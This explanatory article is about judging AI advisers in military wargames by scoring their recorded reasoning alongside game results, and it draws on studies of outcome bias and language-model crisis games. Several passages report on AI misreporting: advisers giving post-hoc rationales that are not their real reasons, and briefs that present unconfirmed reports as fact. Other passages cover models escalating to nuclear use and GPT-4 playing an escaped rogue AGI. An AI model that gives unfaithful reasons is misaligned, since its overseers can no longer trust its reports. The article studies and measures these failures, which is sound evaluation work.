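# Scoring the reasons AI advisers give in wargames together with the results

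## Why the result of a wargame is not enough to judge the advice

A wargame is a representation of a conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. This is close to the definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses nearly the same one in describing how widely the Department of Defense relies on wargames. Officers play them to practise command, and planners play them to find out where a plan would fail. In the last few years, armed forces have also begun to give players an AI adviser that recommends moves. Someone then has to judge the advice, and checking whether the side that took it won is a weak test of its quality.

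A tabletop exercise is similar to a wargame but less structured. A facilitator describes a crisis and the participants discuss how they would respond, often with no formal ruling on what happens next. Some exercises mainly check that staff follow their plans and procedures, whereas players in a wargame are free to depart from them. The difference matters little for judging an adviser, because in both cases people have to choose a course of action before they know how it will turn out.

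### How a game runs, and where the adviser sits

The players are divided into teams, usually blue for one's own side and red for the opponent, and each team has its own goals. The game also has a director, facilitators who keep it on schedule, analysts who take notes, and adjudicators. Play proceeds in turns, also called moves. At the start of each turn, the players receive a description of the situation, which the designers may have deliberately left incomplete. Each team debates what to do and submits its orders. The adjudicators work out how the two sets of orders interact and tell the players what happened. The game clock then jumps forward, perhaps by a day, and the next turn starts from the new position.

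A panel of experts may adjudicate a wargame by ruling on the outcome. In a matrix game, the players themselves agree on how likely an action is to succeed. Stricter games use fixed rules and tables of odds, or run the orders through a computer simulation. Most games mix rules with expert judgement, and many use dice or a random number generator. In its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence insists on an element of chance because chance plays a large part in war.

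The AI adviser makes its recommendation after the player sees the situation and before the player gives orders. In November 2025 the US Air Force asked industry for AI that would draft courses of action (candidate plans) for players to choose from, write orders from the chosen plan, and give commanders analysis during and after play, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. The player can accept, change or ignore the recommendation. That freedom keeps the event a wargame by the standard of NATO Allied Command Transformation, which classes a game in which an automated system makes the decisions as computer-assisted analysis.

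Along with the move, the adviser usually gives its users a rationale, meaning its stated reasons. In an invented example, Blue has to resupply an island, and the adviser recommends the northern strait: "Red's submarines lack the fuel to reach it, so the convoy will get through." The first half of this rationale is a factual claim, and the second is a causal claim, a statement that one thing will bring about or prevent another. Many language models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. Users can't always see it.

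### What a win leaves open

Suppose the convoy arrives and Blue wins. The adviser may deserve the credit, but several other things could have produced the same win.

One reason is that luck affects the result. If an umpire gives a convoy a 70 percent chance of arriving and rolls dice to decide, the advice is equally good whether the ships arrive or sink. Luck would average out over a long series of games, but long series are rare. Cohen (2026) reports in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that the best designers treat their games as very expensive, one-time research projects. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of false lessons from a single run and recommends several games with different players or starting conditions before drawing firm conclusions.

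A single result is weak evidence of whether advice was sound. Suppose that sound advice wins six games in ten and unsound advice wins four. An evaluator who starts out thinking an adviser's advice is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and then watches it win once, should raise the chance that it was sound from 50 percent to only 60 percent. Telling the two kinds apart by results alone takes many more games than most sponsors fund.

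The opponent may also have blundered. If Red's commander forgets the submarines or misreads a rule, Blue can get a win that a competent enemy would have prevented. Blue's own players affect the result too, because they may carry out good advice badly or quietly fix bad advice before they submit their orders. A game produces one final result from many decisions. If a team follows the adviser on three turns, overrules it on four and then wins, the win doesn't show which of those decisions were responsible.

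A move can also win solely because of a game artefact, a feature of the exercise that has no counterpart in the situation it represents. The standard example is the fixed last turn. A player who knows that the game ends on turn six can burn all the fuel on that turn without consequence, while a real commander would have empty tanks the next morning. The tables that settle combat can contain artefacts too. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions against using industrial-age combat tables for a future digital war, and against assuming that the tables in hobby games are accurate.

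The convoy shows how reasons and results come apart. In all four cells below the adviser gives the same recommendation with the same rationale.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasons** | The submarines do lack the fuel. They stay south and the convoy arrives. | The submarines do lack the fuel, but an unlucky roll puts the convoy onto a mine that nobody knew about. |
| **Unsound reasons** | The submarines have fuel to spare, but Red forgets to move them and the convoy arrives. | The submarines have fuel to spare. They sail north and sink the convoy. |

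An evaluator who looks only at results judges the adviser correctly in only two of these cells. In the top right cell, the staff lose a good adviser, or at least some of their trust in it. The error in the bottom left cell is probably worse, because the staff come to trust an adviser more even though it had the enemy's range wrong, and a real enemy may not forget to use its submarines.

### Sound reasons and real reasons

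Grading the rationale as well as the result solves much of this problem, but the grader has to check separately whether the rationale is sound and whether it is faithful, because it can be either without being the other. A rationale is sound if its reasons are true and support the recommended move, and faithful if those reasons are the ones that actually led the adviser to recommend it.

Suppose Blue's commander remarks early in the game that the northern route looks best. The adviser recommends the northern route because of that remark, and would have recommended the southern one if the commander had favored it. It then writes the paragraph about submarine fuel, all of which is true. This rationale is sound but unfaithful, because the adviser wrote it to justify a choice already made on other grounds. Such a justification is called a post-hoc rationale.

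Suppose the adviser's data list the submarines' range as 400 miles when it is actually 4,000. The adviser recommends the northern strait because of the 400-mile figure, and cites it. With the correct figure, its recommendation would change. The rationale is faithful because it gives the adviser's real reason, but unsound because the figure is wrong.

Faithfulness matters even when an adviser's reasons are good. A staff that has read ten sound rationales about fuel and range will expect the eleventh recommendation to rest on fuel and range too. If the adviser has actually been following the commander's hints, that recommendation will be only as good as the commander's hunch, however well it is argued. An unsound but faithful rationale is easier to deal with, because a reader can find the wrong number and fix it.

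Wargamers have long cared about human players' reasons, and NATO's handbook requires players to explain their decisions. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that much of a game's value lies in how and why players decide, especially when the game is played only once or twice, and that this makes the debrief essential. People can't always explain their own motives accurately either, but whoever debriefs them can draw on long experience of how people behave. Panda and Reddie point out that it is hard to work out why a given language model behaves as it does.

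Their main example involves models as players rather than advisers, but the same difficulty applies to advisers. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, across 21 match-ups, and had each model reflect, then forecast, then act. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games. Payne hypothesizes that the models tend to escalate because they were trained on human ratings of their answers. Panda and Reddie stress the text the models learned from, which contains a lot of theory about threats and deterrence but little about how to de-escalate. The two explanations would require different fixes, but both are consistent with the 95 percent figure, so counting outcomes, even over many games, does not show which is right.

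The distinction between judging results and judging reasons also applies to how advisers are built. Outcome-based supervision trains or selects a system only by the result of its answer, here whether the advised side won. Process-based supervision trains or selects it by how it reached the answer, usually by grading the reasons it wrote down. This second method depends on those reasons being faithful. If they had no part in the choice, the developer is rewarding the writing rather than the process behind the advice.

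### AI in military exercises in 2026

The US Air Force has made some progress towards keeping the records that such grading needs. It first used WarMatrix, its software environment for wargames, in GE 26, a two-week game in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. The system recorded decisions, evidence and analytical outputs during play. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. Physics-based models and simulation informed the adjudication, but human judgement remained central.

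In GE 26 the Air Force presented WarMatrix as an aid to planning and adjudication, not as a tool for recommending moves. It may recommend moves later, because the roadmap in the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing slides includes AI generation of courses of action and a "User vs AI" mode. The slides put the first software release in winter 2026. A log of this kind gives an evaluator a very good start. It can show what the players ordered and what evidence they had, but it will show the adviser's reasons only if someone decides to store them.

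The US Army already has a system that is clearly an adviser. COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, generates and compares courses of action for planners, who can show it what they intend by drawing on a shared map. The Army tried it at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026, during Project Convergence Capstone 6. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the trial in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The laboratory stresses that the system cuts planning time from hours or days to seconds.

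The quality figures that the services have published are for the plans. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports on DASH 3, a 2025 experiment in Las Vegas with American, Canadian and British operators. The best machine-made courses of action scored 97 percent for being viable and tactically valid, against 48 percent for human-made ones. The machines needed less than a minute and the people about 19 minutes. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* adds that the 97 percent came from one vendor's tool, using data the vendor had cleaned up beforehand, and that the whole trial was a two-week sprint.

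"Viable" meant roughly that the plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. This is useful to know and does not depend on who won, but it rates only the move, not the adviser's reasons for it. The northern route can be well within the convoy's range even if everything the adviser said about the submarines is false.

Judging by results may soon get even harder. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the service plans to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for the red side as for the blue. Once both teams take advice from similar software, a blue win may be due as much to the failings of red's adviser as to the merits of blue's. The Marine Corps, meanwhile, scheduled a tournament from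 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 in which people play against an AI opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) notes that players will also get a language model to discuss their game data with afterwards, so that they can find the weak points in their decisions. Evaluating an AI adviser requires the reverse, with people reviewing the AI's choices.

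### The order of work

Scoring the reasons together with the result takes five steps, in order. First, the evaluator records the rationale, and the reasoning trace if there is one, before anyone adjudicates the move, so that nobody can revise the reasons to fit what happened. Graders then mark the rationale without knowing how the game went, because people who know a result tend to judge the decision by it. Third, in the after-action review, a structured discussion of what the players intended, what happened, why, and what to change, participants can check the adviser's causal claims against the events of the game. The evaluator then tests faithfulness, for instance by altering a fact that the adviser cited and checking whether the recommendation changes. Finally, the evaluator combines the grade for the reasons with the result of play, giving the result no more weight than the number of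 games justifies.

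## Recording the adviser's reasons before the move is played

The evaluator has to collect the adviser's reasons during the game. The UK Ministry of Defence tells organisers to keep a log of lessons open to every participant throughout play, because people forget the lessons by the end. The problem with an AI adviser is slightly different, because a language model questioned after the game writes a new explanation, and it can fit that explanation to the result if the result is in its prompt.

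The record should be frozen before adjudication at the latest, and preferably before the player gives orders, because a sceptical player can talk an adviser into new reasons. A member of the control staff, who belongs to neither team, saves a time-stamped copy that nobody can edit. If the adviser changes its advice in conversation with the player, the staff member saves each version. They also save the player's actual orders and the exact prompt, model version and settings, since testing what drove the advice later requires rerunning the same situation.

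### Splitting a rationale into claims

In an invented game, Red is blockading an island and Blue has eight turns to keep it supplied. At the start of turn 8, the last one, a convoy is ready to sail with six escorts, and Blue has six more warships in reserve. The adviser recommends committing every reserve ship and gives this rationale:

> Send the whole reserve with the convoy. Red is down to two squadrons and probably won't counter-attack (80 percent), so doubling the escort will get the convoy through. We won't need the reserve later, and our allies will accept the risk.

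Part of the adviser's reasoning may be right and part wrong, so a single mark for the whole argument would be useless. The clerk therefore splits it into claims, starting a new one wherever a statement could be false while the statements around it are true.

| No. | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red has two squadrons left. | Present fact |
| 2 | Red will not counter-attack (80 percent likely). | Forecast with a probability |
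| 3 | Doubling the escort gets the convoy through. | Causal claim |
| 4 | Blue will not need the reserve later. | Forecast without a probability |
| 5 | The allies will accept the risk. | Assumption about other people |

The clerk lists claims 1 and 2 separately, even though the adviser joined them with "and", because either could be wrong without the other. "So" shows that claim 3 depends on the first two, and the clerk records that link because claim 3 loses much of its support if Red really has four squadrons. Otherwise the clerk keeps the adviser's wording, since a paraphrase can easily repair a weak argument. It helps to have two people split the same paragraph separately and compare their lists.

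Splitting also shows where a claim is too vague to check. Claim 2 gives a number and not just "probably", but it still needs a time limit and a definition of a counter-attack. Claim 3 is about a difference, so it needs two probabilities, one that the convoy arrives if it has twelve escorts and one that it arrives if it has six. If the adviser answers 85 percent and 80 percent, the difference is a poor reason for risking the whole reserve. In claim 4, "later" could mean later in the game or later in the war, which are very different on the last turn of a game. The after-action review can test the claim only if the clerk finds out which one the adviser meant.

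The record should also contain three things that the adviser's paragraph leaves out, which are its unstated assumptions, the alternatives it rejected, and what would change its advice. It may have assumed, for instance, that the reserve can reach the convoy in time. Blue could also have sent three ships and kept three, and unless the adviser explains why that was worse, its five claims may support the smaller move just as well. If the adviser says that a third Red squadron would change its advice, someone can test this by showing it a third squadron and seeing what it recommends. The clerk asks about all three after saving the recommendation, and files the answers separately from the original text.

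### Matrix games

Matrix games require human players to give their reasons before anyone rolls the dice. In this format, which the American designer Chris Engle published in 1992, a player announces that something happens and gives reasons why it should succeed. The other players give reasons why it might not. A facilitator weighs both sets of reasons and adjusts the odds accordingly.

In an example from Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory game about unrest in a fictional post-Soviet city, the police chief wants to disperse protesters in an old industrial zone. The chief offers four reasons, including that the officers are experienced and have light armoured vehicles. The other players offer two reasons against, which the facilitator judges to be worth one good one. The chief needs 7 or more on two dice, a 58 percent chance, but adds three to the roll for the three net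 reasons. A roll of 4 or more is now enough, which raises the chance to 92 percent.

Several of the game's practices can also be applied to an AI adviser's record. With only two dice, each reason counts for a lot, which encourages players to give a few good reasons rather than many trivial ones. The facilitator refuses a reason that only repeats an earlier one. Players may rely on reasonable assumptions, such as that police officers have had training, but a claim that the protesters have guns counts only if it is in the briefing or someone has already argued it successfully. Under that rule, the clerk in the blockade game would check whether claim 1 comes from Blue's intelligence briefing or from the adviser's guesswork. When a roll fails, the reasons already given against the action can explain the failure.

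Evaluators of advice should treat this format with care because the reasons help to produce the result. Professional Wargaming's *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis* (2016) notes that there is little academic research on these games and warns that players need facility with language, which may put some members of a multinational group at a disadvantage. Language models have plenty of that facility. In Griffin and Riggs's *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 played an escaped artificial general intelligence against six people who did not know that a machine was playing, while a human operator carried the messages. Griffin and Riggs judged its play confident and competent, and its actions well supported by argument.

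If an adviser writes the arguments in a matrix game, a win partly reflects the facilitator's opinion of its reasons. An evaluator who later adds a grade for those reasons to the result counts them twice. Recording the facilitator's score separately from the dice roll at least makes the overlap visible.

### A record of 329 turns

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the nuclear-crisis games that Panda and Reddie discuss. Payne designed the game so that the models recorded their reasons before each move was played. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

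Every turn had three phases. In the first, reflection, the model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own forecasting skill. In the second phase, it forecast the opponent's next action from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and gave its reasons and a confidence of high, medium or low. In the decision phase, it chose a signal, which declared its intention, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both models finished all three phases before either saw the other's move.

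Each model submitted its action with a private rationale and what Payne calls a consistency statement, which related the action to the forecast. The model had to explain why its action was the best choice if it was below the level it expected from its opponent, or why it accepted the risk if the action was at or above that level. The software passed the text of each phase word for word to the next and stored 90 fields of data per turn, including what each player had seen of its opponent's past behaviour.

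Panda and Reddie call the three-phase design innovative, but object that games between language models produce data on language models and not on how people behave in a crisis. This is a serious objection to using such games to study nuclear war, but it has little force when they are used to evaluate an AI adviser, because the evaluator wants to know about the model.

The table gives the results and the forecasting record. The wins leave out the games in which a model played itself.

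| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | −55 |

The errors are in points on the ladder, which runs from −95 to 1,000. A positive bias means opponents escalated more than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too little.

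An evaluator would have ranked GPT-5.2 last if they saw only the games without a deadline, and first if they saw only the games with one. Payne attributes the reversal to time pressure, since GPT-5.2 held back while there was always another turn and escalated sharply when a deadline made defeat final. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, such as a threatened first strike, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

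The forecast errors are hard to interpret because the models chose from verbal descriptions without seeing the points, which are unevenly spaced. An error of 85 points covers most of the distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but is less than the step from a strategic nuclear threat (850) to a final nuclear warning (950). The models also gave their confidence in words, so nobody can check whether events they thought 80 percent likely happened 80 percent of the time. For an adviser's record, it is better to ask for the probability of a specific event, as in claim 2.

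### Naming a danger and forecasting restraint

For a grader, the most useful turns in Payne's record are those where a model described a danger correctly and then made a forecast that ignored it. In one game limited to 12 turns, Claude was far ahead of GPT-5.2 on turn 11. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that desperation might override this. It then forecast a nuclear demonstration (a test or a remote detonation). GPT-5.2 instead chose a strategic nuclear threat, which targets major cities, and won.

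Gemini did something similar in a first-strike scenario. It wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide the move to a real strategic strike, but it forecast a nuclear threat, which was far lower on the escalation ladder than what GPT-5.2 then did. Payne's explanation is that the models recognised the danger signals but turned them into forecasts of restraint.

A grader who reads only the prose would probably give both models credit for spotting the risk. The credit should depend on whether the risk affected each model's advice, and a grader can tell this only if the record gives a probability and a consequence for each risk. If the blockade adviser mentions that Red might be holding submarines back, the clerk should ask how likely that is and whether the adviser already accounted for it in the 80 percent in claim 2.

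Payne's rules also included accidents. Once a player's action reached the nuclear part of the ladder, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving it one to three rungs higher. Only the affected player knew that this was an accident. At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Accidents twice turned a move by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

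A log of outcomes alone would show GPT-5.2 attacking population centres in two games, but its orders stopped short of that both times. This doesn't make its reasons good, and a grader could fairly mark down a rationale that describes a series of nuclear strikes as controlled and doesn't allow for accidents. But the grader has to judge the order the model gave, and has to judge the opponent's forecast against that order too. On the turn with the expanded campaign, Gemini had predicted maximum conventional effort (100 points). Its forecast was off by 625 points from GPT-5.2's order and by 900 from the outcome after the accident rule was applied. So the record needs separate entries for the order and the outcome.

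The amount of text is a practical problem. Payne's games produced about 2,400 words per turn for the two sides together, and a grader reading 250 words a minute would need 52 hours to read all the games' text once. Short numbered claims let graders do most of their work without the full text and consult it when a claim is disputed.

### Reasons that come first may still not be the cause

Payne wanted to know whether the models' stated reasons informed their decisions or merely accompanied them. The design helps in one respect, because the model writes its reflection before it makes the decision and so cannot base the reflection on it. But the reflection may still not have led to the decision, since something else in the prompt, such as the commander's remark about the northern route, may have produced both. The consistency statement is even weaker evidence, because the model wrote it in the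 same step as the decision and had to justify the action whatever it chose.

Payne leaves open whether the reasons mattered, but offers some evidence that they did. Claude forecast best and won most, though this is weak evidence because with only three models the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six. Claude also wrote about threatening strategic war without waging it, and it never went above the strategic nuclear threat at 850. This match between its words and its moves is more interesting, but a habit from training could produce both. As evidence against, Payne reports that in games without a deadline GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but kept choosing restraint.

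The same difficulty arises in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which had nine models advise a fictional nuclear-armed country on the last round of a crisis. The opponent could not retaliate, and in one version the country was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary. The prompt did not mention morality or civilians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used moral words in 13 of 30 English runs of that version and recommended a launch in one of those 13. It recommended a launch in 11 of the 17 runs without such words.

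Touchent takes this as a sign that the moral words were part of a way of reasoning rather than added afterwards, but concedes that it does not establish a cause, because the model generates the reasoning and the decision together. A model that was already likely to choose restraint would probably also write about moral objections to a strike. Only a faithfulness test could settle whether the words affected the decision.

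### Asking for reasons can change the advice

Asking an adviser for its reasons can change what it recommends. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models simple choices between gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. One prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, another for the letter and one sentence of explanation, and a third for the letter and a brief mathematical explanation. The models answered every question ten times. Ge and colleagues then compared the choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the option with the higher average payoff, which in this example is the gamble.

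Asking for explanations mostly affected what Ge and colleagues call conversational models, which have no special training in mathematical reasoning. A request for one sentence moved most of these models closer to the imaginary player. A request for mathematics often moved them part of the way back, perhaps because they wrote more without calculating any better. But both kinds of request moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the player. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, though two shifted noticeably when they had to show the mathematics.

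The study covers only three basic pairs of small gambles, so its results may not carry over to naval operations. It also leaves open whether it matters if the model explains before or after choosing. But it shows that an evaluator cannot assume that asking for reasons leaves the choice unchanged, especially with a conversational model.

In Touchent's crisis the effect was much larger. With the ordinary English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the unnecessary nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs. When Touchent added an instruction to think, reason and write all its analysis in English, the figure rose to 93 percent. When the added instruction specified Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the figure was 37 percent. An instruction that reads like a request for fuller notes therefore more than doubled the rate of strike recommendations, and the language it specified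 also mattered. Touchent ran this comparison on only one model, set to low reasoning effort, and other models may react less.

Making an adviser fill in a form with claims, probabilities and rejected alternatives may change what it recommends, so the evaluator may be grading a different adviser from the one the staff will use. One solution is to always require the form, in exercises and in service, with the same wording and in the same language. Another is to let the adviser recommend a move as usual, lock the recommendation, and only then ask for the form, so that the form cannot affect it. Answers written afterwards cannot have driven the recommendation, though, so only the original rationale and the reasoning trace might contain the adviser's real reasons. The second solution is usually better for an adviser already in service, because it leaves the advice as the staff would have received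 it.

Before the exercise, the evaluator can measure how much the form affects the advice by running a dozen saved positions several times each, with the form and without it. If the blockade adviser commits the whole reserve in nine runs out of ten without the form and in four out of ten with it, the form is influencing the advice, and grades from one version are weak evidence about the other.

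## Grading the reasons before the result is known

Once the adviser's claims are recorded, the evaluator can pass them to the graders, who may be people or AI models. The graders can work a week after the game ends, provided that they don't know the result. Keeping it from them is worthwhile because people who know a result let it influence how they judge the decision, even when they believe that it shouldn't. This can be hard to arrange, since the officers best qualified to judge a naval plan may have just watched it succeed or fail.

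### Outcome bias

Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short accounts of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Another account was identical except that the man died. The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind it.

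Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision succeeded. The design probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it.

A result can be fair evidence about a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies may have ignored a warning sign that the file leaves out. Baron and Hershey ruled out this possibility in a later experiment with gambles, in which a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event and participants knew everything the gambler knew. When a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it an average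 of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The result of the rejected option also affected the ratings. When he took the guaranteed $200, his choice averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

A grader is in the same position as these participants. The record holds the exact prompt, so the grader can see everything the adviser was told. The result adds no information about how well the adviser reasoned from it. The result helps to check particular claims in the after-action review, but that check can wait until the grades are locked.

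Asking graders to ignore the result is not enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias anyway. Four of the eight said they had not considered results, yet all four had rated the successes higher.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one ending, as someone grading a single wargame would. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Among the 44 people who said that the result shouldn't count, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96.

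Those 44 were a small minority. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant that one should definitely take the result into account. An evaluator who relies on instructions would therefore have to persuade many graders that they should ignore the result, and even then the graders couldn't ignore it.

Both studies used lay people and medical cases, and Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias, so experienced officers may do better. But hindsight can distort grades more in a wargame, because people who know that something happened also tend to think it was more likely all along. Baron and Hershey excluded that effect by stating the probabilities. Nobody can state the true chance that Red would counter-attack in the blockade game, so a grader who knows that it did will probably find the adviser's 80 percent forecast of restraint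 foolish as well as wrong.

### Writing the rubric

A grader who doesn't know the result can still be swayed by confident prose, and two graders may look for different things. A rubric, a written list of usually weighted criteria, makes them look for the same things. Scale AI, a defence contractor, published a detailed one for military planning in October 2026. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses this rubric to test language models on mission analysis, the stage when a staff reads its orders and intelligence and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution.

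MA-Bench has ten scenarios. In each, the model receives ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory staff documents, all invented, and writes a brief. In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, American forces are protecting civilians in Cuba, and the staff also has orders to plan for regime change but not to start it.

Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items for the ten scenarios and froze them before grading began. Each item tests one thing, so an order to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" becomes two items, just as the clerk in the blockade game splits claims joined by "and". Each item also cites the document or doctrine behind it and contains enough information for a grader to mark it without opening the packet. No item gives credit for style.

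The items require three levels of inference. At level 1, the answer appears in a single document, for example that the President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. Level 2 items require the staff to combine several facts. At level 3, the staff has to infer an answer that appears in none of the documents. One such item is whether the brief points out the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change, since the planning could make the protection look like a pretext for invasion.

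Across 16 models, the pass rate was 58 percent at level 1, 49 percent at level 2 and 33 percent at level 3, and every model's rate fell at each higher level. A rubric with mostly level 1 items would therefore score an adviser too highly. Level 1 items are also the easiest to write, so rubric writers need to set a quota for harder ones.

Mission analysis stops before anyone recommends a move, so a rubric for an adviser needs items that MA-Bench lacks, above all on why the recommended move is better than the alternatives. The authors should write the items from the briefing, before they see the adviser's rationale, and should leave open which move is right. In the blockade game, an adviser who argues well for keeping the reserve in port should be able to earn full marks.

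### From marks to a score

A critically important MA-Bench item is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. Some items describe a wrong move, and the brief loses 5 points for making one, or 9 if the move is so serious that credit earned elsewhere shouldn't make up for it. In one scenario, the brief loses 9 points if it states as confirmed fact that Iranian proxies carried out an attack, when the intelligence summary reports this with only moderate confidence.

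The same scheme works for the blockade adviser, who wanted to send the whole reserve with the convoy. Suppose the briefing does report two Red squadrons and notes that the allies have not yet replied to Blue's request.

| Item | Level | Weight | In the rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Red's strength as the briefing reports it | 1 | +9 | Yes |
| Estimates how likely Red is to counter-attack | 2 | +5 | Yes |
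| Explains why this number of escorts is better than fewer or more | 3 | +5 | No |
| Names a fact that would change the advice | 3 | +2 | No |
| Wrong move: treats the allies' consent as settled | 1 | −5 | Yes |

The score is the weight earned, minus the weight of any wrong moves, divided by the total positive weight:

(9 + 5 − 5) / (9 + 5 + 5 + 2) = 9 / 21 = 0.43

A perfect rationale scores 1. Without the mistake about the allies, this one would have scored 14/21, or 0.67. A rationale that made the mistake and earned nothing would score −0.24. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues keep negative scores because rounding them up to zero would hide the wrong moves.

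An adviser that gave Red's strength correctly, said nothing else and made no mistakes would also score 9/21. This adviser needs to say more, while the other needs to stop inventing consent, so the evaluator should report the number of wrong moves beside the score. In MA-Bench, which also reports both, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but came only fifth on the overall score.

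When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ranked the models by the plain share of items each got right, the order was nearly the same as with the weights. A committee with limited time should therefore spend it on the items rather than on the exact weights.

### Most failures are omissions

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted 31,882 failures by keywords in the grader's explanations. They attributed 60 percent to omissions and less than 2 percent to incorrect or unsupported statements, and left 28 percent unclassified. A grader who reads a rationale looking for errors in what it says will miss most of what is wrong with it, because most of the faults are omissions.

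One brief on Gulf Guardian referred to "willing regional partners". It cited the packet's table of seven partner governments three times but never named any of them. The brief would have passed a citation check, but a staff officer could not have used it to tell which embassies to call. It also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

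The low share of false statements may understate how often the models invent facts. The grader in MA-Bench is an AI model that sees the brief and the rubric but not the briefing packet, so an invented fact lowers the score only if the rubric anticipates it. Each brief made three to five of the wrong moves that the rubric does list, often by treating an unconfirmed report as fact. An evaluator can close the gap by having someone check each numbered claim against the packet, in addition to using the rubric.

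Longer answers cover more items, so an adviser could raise its score by mentioning everything. MA-Bench therefore discards any text beyond 3,000 words. With this cap, the rank correlation between answer length and score was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. Without it, the correlation was 0.70, and the average model scored about 0.10 higher. The drawback is that many models exceeded the cap and lost the end of their briefs. But the cap is also realistic for an adviser, because a commander with ten minutes to decide needs the reasons that matter most.

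Nobody knows whether 62 percent is good, because MA-Bench has no human baseline. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used their experts' time on the rubric instead. They also haven't tested whether experts who read the briefs as a whole would judge the higher-scoring ones to be better analysis. With only ten scenarios, the scores separate the best models from the worst but not from those ranked next to them. The rubric also applies only to the written brief, so a rationale the model came up with after making its choice can get full marks.

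### Questioning the adviser

An examiner in conversation can question whatever sounds weak, including points that the writers of a list of items did not foresee. The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, examines its students this way. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes MilBench, a pilot in which faculty gave the college's oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Three panels, with eight examiners between them, each questioned all four models by voice in February and March 2026. They took two or three opening questions from the students' list and then asked whatever they liked. They graded integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication, with equal weight for each.

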